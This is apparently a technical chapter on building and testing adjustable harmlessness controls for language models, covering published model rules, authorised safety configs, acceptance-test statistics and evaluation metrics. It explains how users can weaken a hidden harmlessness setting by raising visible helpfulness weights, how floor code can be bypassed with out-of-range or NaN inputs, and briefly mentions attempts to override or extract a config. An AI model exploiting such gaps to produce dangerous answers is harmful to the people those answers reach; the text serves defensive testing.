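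The same filter position can block different content in the Gemini API and on Google Cloud. In the Gemini API, Google blocks content according to how likely it is to be unsafe, regardless of how severe the harm would be, so "The robot punched me" might score higher than "The robot slashed me up". On Google Cloud, the API's default method also counts severity.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also published rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that hard safety rules take priority over a request for help making a bomb, while a user's request to be roasted generally takes priority over the default against abuse. Some defaults, such as tone, can shift with the context, but users have to ask explicitly to change others, such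 as objectivity. Users under 18 get additional safeguards, and OpenAI clarified its principles for teenagers in an August 2026 update, recorded in its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has a similar division. Anthropic sets "hard constraints" for a few high-stakes behaviours, because fixed rules are more predictable and easier to test. One is never to give meaningful help with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026). Elsewhere, Anthropic relies on the model's judgement, because rigid rules can work badly in situations nobody foresaw.

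A hard rule forbids an answer however helpful it is, whereas enough helpfulness can outweigh even a large harmlessness weight. Under a weighted sum with w = 0.5, an answer that scores 5 points lower on harmlessness still wins if it scores 6 points higher on helpfulness. But the rules describe the behaviour a company wants, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully match the Model Spec. OpenAI also leaves training details out of the document, so readers can't learn from it whether the company scores helpfulness and harmlessness separately, or with what weights.

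### Letting authorised customers change the safety rules

*Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) keeps a safety control but restricts who can use it. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues argue that a single standard is too restrictive for some legitimate users. For example, game studios need violent dialogue, and people who run harassment training have to recognise discriminatory language. Standards also differ between places. Alcohol is legal for adults in most Western countries but prohibited in many countries elsewhere.

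One alternative to a harmlessness weight is a safety config, a description in ordinary language of what the model may and may not produce, placed at the start of the system prompt. A sample config for a game studio allows blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. A harmlessness weight can't express that distinction, and lowering it far enough to permit gore could also make the model less cautious about explosives.

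The procedure has three steps.

1. An authorised person at the customer, such as a safety expert at the game studio, writes a config.
2. The provider reviews the config and changes it where necessary.
3. The provider gives the customer a version of the model with the approved config already in place, for example through a private connection.

Ordinary users only ever reach this version, so they can't submit a config of their own.

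To train the model, Zhang and colleagues defined eight categories of risk. Each config allows some of them and forbids the rest, which gives 256 combinations, and wording each combination ten ways gives 2,560 configs. They then penalised answers lightly for each allowed risk, more for not addressing the question, and most for each forbidden risk. If the penalties were 0.1, 1 and 3, a violent scene would get 0.1 under a config that allows violence and 3 under one that forbids it, while a refusal would get 1 under both. DPO on pairs ranked this way teaches the model to write the scene when violence is allowed and refuse when it is forbidden.

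They compared the trained model with the original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which simply received the config in its prompt. GPT-4o judged the answers.

| | Helpful and within the config | Helpful but forbidden by the config |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, risk categories used in training | 23.7% | 2.0% |
| Trained model, same categories | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| Original model, configs with new categories | 14.7% | 2.9% |
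| Trained model, configs with new categories | 42.8% | 8.0% |

The trained model gave more than twice as many useful answers within the rules, but it also broke the rules more than twice as often. The original model broke few rules partly because it was so restrictive. When Zhang and colleagues had the trained model check its own answers and replace the forbidden ones with refusals, violations in the first set of categories fell from 5.2% to 3.0%, and useful answers fell from 52.0% to 45.5%. In a separate test on 200 prompts written by specialists, human judges found 8.0% of the trained model's answers helpful but forbidden.

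Reviewing a config settles what the model should do, but the provider still has to test whether the model follows the config. Users can also try to override it by typing new instructions, as they can with weights written in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They report that the model stayed robust on four general safety benchmarks, but those don't directly test attempts to replace the config. They suggest also training the model to prioritize the provider's instructions over the user's.

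### Why a hidden dimension can still move

Even if users cannot change a model's harmlessness setting, they can make the model less harmless by changing the settings they can see, when those settings reward more harmful answers.

Suppose an operator stores a harmlessness weight of 0.3 that users never see, and users choose a helpfulness weight, a, between 0.3 and 1.2. The system maximises

a × helpfulness + 0.3 × harmlessness

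The dangerous request in the running example has leads of 1 on helpfulness and 2 on harmlessness. With β = 0.1, the log-odds of complying are −2.2 + (a − 0.6)/0.1. The third column below gives the model's compliance rate, and the last column gives the harmlessness weight the operator would have to store to keep that rate at 1%.

| Helpfulness weight chosen by the user | Harmlessness as a share of the total, w | Model complies | Stored weight needed for 1% |
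|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.6% | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 4% | 0.37 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 23% | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 69% | 0.57 |
| 1.2 | 0.20 | 98% | 0.72 |

Compliance rises from under 1% to 98%, even though the user has only asked for more helpfulness and the hidden harmlessness weight is 0.3 in every row. (Compliance at a given w differs somewhat from the earlier examples because a larger total weight weakens the anchor to the reference model.) To keep the behaviour constant, the operator would have to raise the hidden weight as the user raises helpfulness.

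The operator can limit the problem by fixing harmlessness at 30% of the total weight and letting users divide the other 70% among the visible qualities. Compliance in this example then can't exceed 23%, the same as with a floor of 0.3, but users can still change it considerably within that limit. Suppose they choose between helpfulness and brevity, and the compliant answer and the refusal are equally brief. An even split gives helpfulness a weight of 0.35, and the model complies 0.9% of the time. Moving the whole 70% to helpfulness raises compliance to 23%.

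This also happens in real training, where Li and colleagues' helpfulness-only model gave fewer harmless answers. A control for a quality that doesn't differ between complying and refusing would not have this effect. For example, if users could adjust only emoji use, and the complying and refusing responses had the same number of emojis, compliance would be the same at every setting. A designer who hides harmlessness therefore has to consider how the visible controls affect it.

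### Measuring which qualities conflict

Tsoi and Dönmez tested two ways to predict, before training, whether two qualities will conflict. The first is the conflict rate, which is the share of answer pairs, labelled for both qualities, in which the two qualities favour different answers. The second is the score correlation, which measures whether answers that score well on one quality also score well on the other. The reference model writes one answer to each test prompt, and a reward model scores each answer on both qualities.

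They paired helpfulness with each of seven other qualities and trained models at several weights for each pair. For verbosity, they trained once towards longer answers and once towards shorter ones. People rated the HelpSteer answers, and GPT-4 rated the UltraFeedback answers.

| Quality paired with helpfulness | Conflict rate | Score correlation | Weights at which both qualities improved |
|---|---|---|---|
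| HelpSteer: correctness | 2.7% | 0.98 | all |
| HelpSteer: coherence | 6.7% | 0.91 | all |
| HelpSteer: complexity | 20.2% | 0.10 | two of five |
| HelpSteer: longer answers | 22.6% | −0.16 | one |
| HelpSteer: shorter answers | 77.4% | 0.16 | none |
| UltraFeedback: honesty | 18.1% | 0.85 | none |
| UltraFeedback: instruction-following | 16.4% | 0.88 | none |
| UltraFeedback: truthfulness | 19.2% | 0.81 | none |

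The measurements predicted the HelpSteer results well but failed on UltraFeedback. High correlations there suggested that both qualities would improve together, but they never did, and neither measurement explained why.

Part of the apparent conflict came from how the models generated text. Some of the UltraFeedback models wrote about 970 words on average, and more than 95% of their answers repeated a sequence of four words. Tsoi and Dönmez regenerated the answers with limits on repetition, which cut the average length by 59%. Both UltraFeedback scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15, more than the gain of about 0.07 that training had produced for correctness in one HelpSteer model. The HelpSteer scores barely changed, although those answers also became about half as long. The same reward model scored both sets of answers, so it is unclear whether the new answers were better or the reward model just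 penalises repetition.

Tsoi and Dönmez recommend training a single model when two qualities have a high correlation and a low conflict rate. They would consider a control when the correlation is low and the conflict rate is high, after checking length and repetition. They did not apply these measurements to helpfulness and harmlessness, but they treat the two as a real conflict, which makes the pair a strong candidate for a control by their criteria. However, the measurements only show where a control would have an effect, not whether users should have it.

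A designer who has decided to hide harmlessness can use the measurements to choose which qualities to offer, keeping those that rarely conflict with it. Dangerous requests need a separate calculation because they are a small part of most datasets. Suppose 5% of the labelled pairs concern dangerous requests, and a "direct tone" label conflicts with harmlessness in 80% of those but only 5% of the rest. The overall conflict rate is 8.75%, close to the rate for coherence in the table, so a designer who checked only that figure would miss the conflict on dangerous requests.

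### Showing the setting without letting users lower it

Rame and colleagues argued for visible weights on grounds of accountability. Tsoi and Dönmez would also let the people affected choose which trade-offs to expose. OpenAI defends public rules by arguing that if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people couldn't debate which requests a model should refuse. Public rules also help people tell a bug from intended behaviour. When a system with a hidden weight refuses a request, the user can't tell whether the designers intended the refusal, the reward model made a mistake, or another setting had a side effect.

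The case for hiding the harmlessness control is that the person who lowers it may not be the one who is harmed. Someone who asks how to commit insurance fraud has every reason to choose w = 0. This is why Zhang and colleagues keep their controllable model away from end users. Hiding the control removes the easiest way to misuse the system, but the designers then decide alone how cautious the model should be with everyone, including people with good reasons for wanting fewer refusals.

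Much of this disagreement comes from treating harmlessness as one quality. Whether a story may contain swearing or a character who opens a bar mostly concerns its readers, who can reasonably want different answers, but instructions for fraud or weapons affect people who had no say. Google's filters and Zhang and colleagues' configs both separate categories of harm, so a customer can relax one without relaxing the others. Designers still have to decide which categories nobody may relax, and people will disagree about that, but they will be disagreeing about specific kinds of content instead of a single number for harmlessness.

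For the categories that remain fixed, designers can publish the setting without letting users lower it. They might also let users raise it, since the main effect would be more refusals of those users' own questions. Google already does part of this for developers on Google Cloud. It returns one code when an adjustable filter blocks an answer and a different one when a fixed filter blocks prohibited content, so developers know which decisions they can change. Publishing the setting may also reduce one risk that Zhang and colleagues mention, that users will trick the model into revealing its config, because less of it would be secret.

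A company can publish its rules without giving users a vote on them. OpenAI reports that public feedback has led to many changes in the Model Spec, but its staff approve the final text. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar says Anthropic's constitution contributes meaningfully to transparency, including on points that might embarrass the company, such as generally putting Anthropic's interests ahead of users' interests. He also thinks the transparency could have been more meaningful.

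People also learn little from a published weight alone, because its effect depends on the rest of the system. In the worked example, a model with a harmlessness weight of 0.3 complies with a dangerous request 0.6% of the time at one helpfulness setting and 98% at another. The operator can instead show, beside each visible setting, the share of dangerous test requests the model answered and the share of innocent ones it refused.

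## Testing whether the limit holds at every setting

An acceptance test is the natural way for an operator to measure how often each setting produces harmful answers and needless refusals. It is a fixed set of checks that the service must pass before release and again after any change to the model, the reward models or the serving code.

### Check the weight before the answers

The easiest check, which needs no judge, is to request every position of the harmlessness control, including 0, 1 and values outside that range, and read from the server log which weight reached the model. If the floor is 0.3, the log should show no weight below 0.3.

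Testing out-of-range requests exposes bugs. With a minimum of m = 0.3, the rescaling rule w′ = m + (1 − m) · w turns a request for −0.2 into 0.16 and a request for −0.43 into about zero, so the code has to clamp the request to between 0 and 1 before rescaling. The tester should also send an empty value, text, NaN ("not a number") and weights that don't sum to 1. If the service divides by the total after applying the floor, weights of 0.3 for harmlessness and 9 for helpfulness become a harmlessness weight of about 0.03, which is below the floor. In Python, max(w, 0.3) returns NaN when w is NaN.

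The tester can then turn random sampling off and compare answers. If the service raises every weight below 0.3 to 0.3, requests for 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 should all give the same text, apart from small differences caused by numerical variation on some servers. If the answers clearly differ, the model still receives the original weight somewhere, perhaps in the prompt.

For two qualities, most researchers sweep w from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The sweep should include the endpoints, but testing only those can miss the most harmful answer. When Xie and colleagues asked how to vandalise a classroom, PARM, the reward model that takes the user's weights as input, steered the chat model to its most harmful answer at w = 0.1 (−38.00), not at w = 0 (−34.50). Where two neighbouring settings give very different results, the tester should add settings between them.

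Grids for three qualities often leave gaps where harmlessness has the least weight. Xie and colleagues tested UniARM at 36 settings, 11 of which put no weight on harmlessness. Xie and colleagues tested MI-EPO, a conditioned model, at 13 settings, only two of which put no weight on harmlessness. One puts all the weight on helpfulness and the other puts all of it on humour, so an even split between helpfulness and humour was not tested.

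The sweep has to cover every other control a user can move, because a visible control can weaken a hidden one. Three controls with 11 positions each have 1,331 combinations. A smaller sweep tests all 11 positions of w with each of the other two controls at its lowest, middle and highest position, for 99 combinations.

### Three groups of prompts

At each setting the tester runs three groups of prompts, none of them used in training:

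- ordinary requests, such as a question about the health benefits of yogurt
- harmless requests that sound risky, such as how to kill a process on a computer
- clearly harmful requests, covering every kind of harm the limit is meant to prevent

The tester counts harmful answers in all three groups and needless refusals in the first two. An answer that declines the dangerous part of a request and helps with the rest counts as neither.

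The ordinary group also guards against a false pass, since a model that writes gibberish rarely produces harmful content. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), a set of tests for methods that steer language models, checks for such side effects. It has an AI judge score fluency and uses standard tests of language understanding, general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. A builder can run a few of these at each end of the slider.

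The tester should set the limits in advance, for example at most 2% harmful answers and 10% needless refusals, and apply them to the worst setting. Suppose ten settings give harmful answers 0.2% of the time and an eleventh gives them 12% of the time. The average is 1.3%, which is within the limit, even though any user can choose the eleventh setting. The worst setting for harmful answers will usually be near the bottom of the slider and the worst for needless refusals near the top, so the tester should check each limit separately.

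### How many prompts

If a setting's true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a setting gives no harmful answers to 300 harmful prompts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.99%. This result therefore can't show that the setting never gives a harmful answer, only that it probably does so less than 1% of the time.

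Eleven settings give chance eleven opportunities. Suppose every setting has a true rate of 1%, and the operator opens to users whichever settings come through 300 prompts cleanly. Each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. With different prompts for each setting, the chance that at least one passes is 42%. The usual correction divides the 5% by the number of settings:

p = 1 − (0.05/11)^(1/300) ≈ 1.8%

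With this correction, the operator can be 95% confident that all eleven bounds hold together, even if every setting uses the same prompts. (An operator who releases the service only if all eleven settings are clean can keep the 1% figure, because the setting that is truly the worst still has to pass its own 300 prompts.)

| Settings tested | Bound after no failures in 300 prompts each | Prompts per setting for a 1% bound |
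|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 11 | 1.8% | 537 |
| 99 | 2.5% | 756 |

Testing more settings loosens the bound only slightly, but confirming a lower limit takes many more prompts. Bounding the rate of harmful answers at 0.1% across 11 settings takes about 5,400 prompts per setting, or 59,000 answers. Failures also raise the bound. For a single setting, one harmful answer in 300 raises it to 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%.

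The arithmetic assumes that the prompts are independent and resemble those the service will receive. Three hundred prompts made by rewording 30 questions may provide little more evidence than 30 independent prompts, for which the bound is 9.5%. The bound applies only to prompts like those in the test, so it does not cover a determined attacker, who can search for wordings that produce a harmful answer and regenerate answers.

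Needless refusals are common enough to estimate directly. If the model refuses 30 of 300 harmless but risky-sounding questions at one setting, the rate is 10%, give or take 3.4 points.

### Why the usual scores fall when a floor goes in

Papers on user-set weights seldom report such counts. They report hypervolume, the area between the front and a reference point. Suppose a system has three settings, w = 0, 0.5 and 1, whose scores for helpfulness and harmlessness are (1.0, 0.2), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.9). Measured from (0, 0), the area is

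1.0 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.67

A floor that removes the least harmless setting lowers the hypervolume to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.63, so the safer system gets a lower score. Removing the most harmless setting instead would lower it further, to 0.52, so the measure doesn't reward harm as such. Hypervolume falls whenever a system loses a setting at either extreme, and a floor removes one by design.

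The size of the penalty depends on the reference point. Lee and colleagues place theirs slightly below the worst score that any compared method reached at any setting. If another method's very harmful answers moved the reference point from 0 to −1 on harmlessness, the same floor would reduce the hypervolume by 14% instead of 6%.

Hypervolume also doesn't penalize failures. If a fourth setting scored 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness, worse than the other three on both, the area would still be 0.67. It would also stay at 0.67 if the slider were reversed, because the calculation doesn't use the weights that produced each point. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that read a user's weights, adds that a system can get a high hypervolume even if it comes close to the ideal front only some of the time.

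The other common scores have limitations of their own. The table shows each one for the same three settings, before and after a floor that gives the w = 0 user the middle answer. Higher is better except for sparsity and the preference gap.

| Score | No floor | Floor | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 0.67 | 0.63 | Which setting produced which answer |
| Average weighted score (mean inner product) | 0.87 | 0.80 | Any harm done at w = 0, where harmlessness has no weight |
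| Expected utility: the average of the best weighted score available for each w | 0.87 | 0.80 | Whether the user actually gets the best available answer |
| Cosine similarity between weights and scores | 0.95 | 0.89 | Whether the answer is too harmful or too cautious |
| Rank correlation between w and harmlessness | 1.00 | 0.87 | How harmful the answers are |
| Lowest weighted score | 0.70 | 0.70 | Any harm done at w = 0 |
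| Preference gap: highest weighted score minus lowest | 0.30 | 0.20 | Whether the weights have any effect |
| Sparsity: the average squared gap between neighbouring points | 0.19 | 0.18 | Whether the weights have any effect |

The floor lowers the first five scores. The average weighted score, which most of these papers report beside hypervolume, has the most dangerous gap because it gives no weight to the harmlessness score at w = 0. If that score fell from 0.2 to −50, the average would still be 0.87.

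These gaps show up in trained systems. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) compared a game-playing agent that uses the user's weights with two that ignore them. In Snake, an agent that ignored the weights had a hypervolume of 1.17, against 1.02 for the one that used them, and both had a cosine similarity of 0.78. In a battle-arena game, the corresponding hypervolumes were 1.33 and 0.37.

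They recommend calculating a separate rank correlation, from −1 to 1, between each quality's weight and the result for that quality. In Tetris, the correlations for the three goals ranged from 0.70 to 0.87. In Snake, the correlation was 0.96 for avoiding death but −0.66 for eating corpses, so the agent tended to eat fewer corpses as the weight on eating them went up.

Harmlessness needs a separate correlation because He and colleagues check the order of their settings by the angle of each average result from a fixed point, which combines the qualities. If harmlessness stayed at 0.6 while helpfulness fell from 1.0 to 0.5 as w rose, the angles would be in perfect order, although the harmlessness control had no effect on harmlessness. Even a separate rank correlation changes little when harmlessness has a floor. With 11 settings and a floor of 0.3, it falls only from 1 to 0.98.

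The MI-EPO paper also measures how widely scores vary within one setting, using the determinant of their covariance matrix. For two qualities, this is the product of the variances minus the square of the covariance. Suppose a model answers the filing-cabinet question with the lock-picking instructions (4, −2) half the time and the refusal (1, 2) the other half. The variances are 2.25 and 4 and the covariance is −3, so the determinant is 2.25 × 4 − (−3)² = 0. That counts as perfect stability, even though the user gets a dangerous answer half the time. Counting harmful answers avoids this problem.

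### Who scores the answers

One easy extra check is to re-score the answers with reward models not used in training, as Lee and colleagues did for MAESTRO. But an acceptance limit also requires a judge whose scores are meaningful in absolute terms. Tsoi and Dönmez point out that a constant bias in a reward model doesn't change which of two models it ranks higher. The same bias can turn a fail into a pass when the test is whether a score falls below a fixed limit.

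People should therefore decide what counts as harmful. They can't easily read every answer, so an automatic judge can screen them all while people check everything it flags and a random sample of what it clears. The tester can also plant answers known to be harmful. If the judge flags 90% of them, the bound rises from 1.8% to 2.0%. If it flags half, the bound rises to 3.6%.

Length and repetition distorted reward-model scores in Tsoi and Dönmez's experiments. The tester should therefore record both for every answer and, if they change along with the scores, repeat the test with repetition limited.

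Small differences between settings need an error range. Tsoi and Dönmez use a paired bootstrap, which compares two models on the same prompts, redraws the list of prompts at random many times, and takes the range that holds 95% of the resulting differences. For models made by averaging two neighbouring adapters, this range included zero in 5 of 10 comparisons with directly trained models. They stress that this means they detected no difference, not that the models are the same. A merged model needs its own test even when both its neighbours have passed.

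Retraining a system with a different random seed can produce a different model. Across Lee and colleagues' five runs on BeaverTails, the standard deviation of the lowest weighted score was 0.03 for MAESTRO but 0.08 for Rewards-in-Context, whose average was so close to zero that the score's sign could change from run to run. Training with several seeds shows whether a method is reliable, but the sample-size bound applies only to the model that produced the answers, so a retrained model must be tested again.

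### Signs of trouble

A jump in harmlessness between neighbouring settings may be chance, which can be checked with more prompts or another seed. If the jump persists, it can mean that β is so small that the control acts as a switch, that the service has loaded the wrong model for one setting, or that the model has not learned to separate helpfulness from harmlessness. On the vandalism question, PARM's harmlessness score stayed between −32 and −38 from w = 0 to w = 0.5, then rose to −5.59 at 0.6 and 15.69 at 0.7. The slider effectively had two positions, and a floor of 0.5 would have made little difference to the harmlessness of that answer.

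Saturation, where the score stops changing as the control moves, is acceptable at the safe end if the answers have no harm left to remove, as was probably the case with PARM's high settings on another prompt. At the harmful end, it is a failure. If the score is flat across the whole range, there may be no trade-off to adjust. When Lee and colleagues paired faithfulness with a different reward model for summaries, MAESTRO gave nearly identical answers at every setting, and even models trained separately for each weight barely differed. Helpfulness and harmlessness do conflict, so a flat line there more likely means that the model is not responding to the weights.

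A smooth curve that runs the wrong way is usually caused by a swapped weight convention. If code that uses w for the helpfulness weight is copied into a service that uses w for harmlessness, a minimum weight becomes a maximum. In the game Snake, de las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect that badly designed rewards are the cause.

Sometimes harmlessness changes when the user moves a control for something else, such as length. The harmlessness share may have shrunk when the service rescaled the weights, or the other quality's reward may favour riskier answers. The model may also just be bad at changing one thing at a time, and this is common. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked language models to rewrite texts to be, for example, slightly more formal or much shorter. They measured reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary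 and length, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and split the error in two:

- miscalibration = error along the requested direction / size of the requested change
- side effect = movement in other directions / total movement

If a user asks for 0.3 more formality and the text becomes 0.2 more formal and 0.4 longer, the miscalibration is 0.1/0.3 = 0.33. The side effect is the unrequested change divided by the total change, or 0.4/0.45 = 0.89. Even the lowest median side effect in Chang and colleagues' main comparison, from Llama 3.3 70B, was 0.72. Telling models to change nothing else didn't solve the problem. Generating many rewrites and keeping the best one reduced it, but took a lot of computation. Chang and colleagues didn't measure harmlessness, but a builder can add it as a fifth scale that no request should move.

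### How far the published tests reach

Most tests of a harmlessness slider, including those in Tsoi and Dönmez, Lee and colleagues, and the MI-EPO paper, use models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and generate one reply per prompt. They report average reward scores, which don't show how many answers at each setting a person would call harmful.

Xie and colleagues steered a 65-billion-parameter model, and also used 7-billion-parameter reward models to steer a frozen 13-billion-parameter one on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With the 13-billion-parameter model, UniARM had a hypervolume of 125.62, compared with 119.16 for PARM. The large model never saw the weights in either case, so these results are weak evidence about large models that read the weights themselves. Chang and colleagues tested larger models, including GPT-4.1, and found that larger and newer models did not have much lower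 overall error, but their task was a single rewrite of a harmless text.

Longer conversations are mostly untested. The prompts in the MI-EPO experiments with Qwen3-8B came from recorded multi-turn dialogues, but the model wrote only one reply of at most 128 tokens, roughly 100 words. Lee and colleagues used the same limit, so neither test would catch an answer that became dangerous after that point.

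These tests also do not cover a user who moves the slider partway through a conversation. In the nearest published case, De las Heras Molins and colleagues changed the weights halfway through a game of Tetris, and the agent switched to the new goal after a short lag caused by its memory of earlier play. A chat model's earlier answers stay in its context, so raising w after a harmful answer may not restore full caution immediately. The acceptance test should include conversations in which w changes in both directions.
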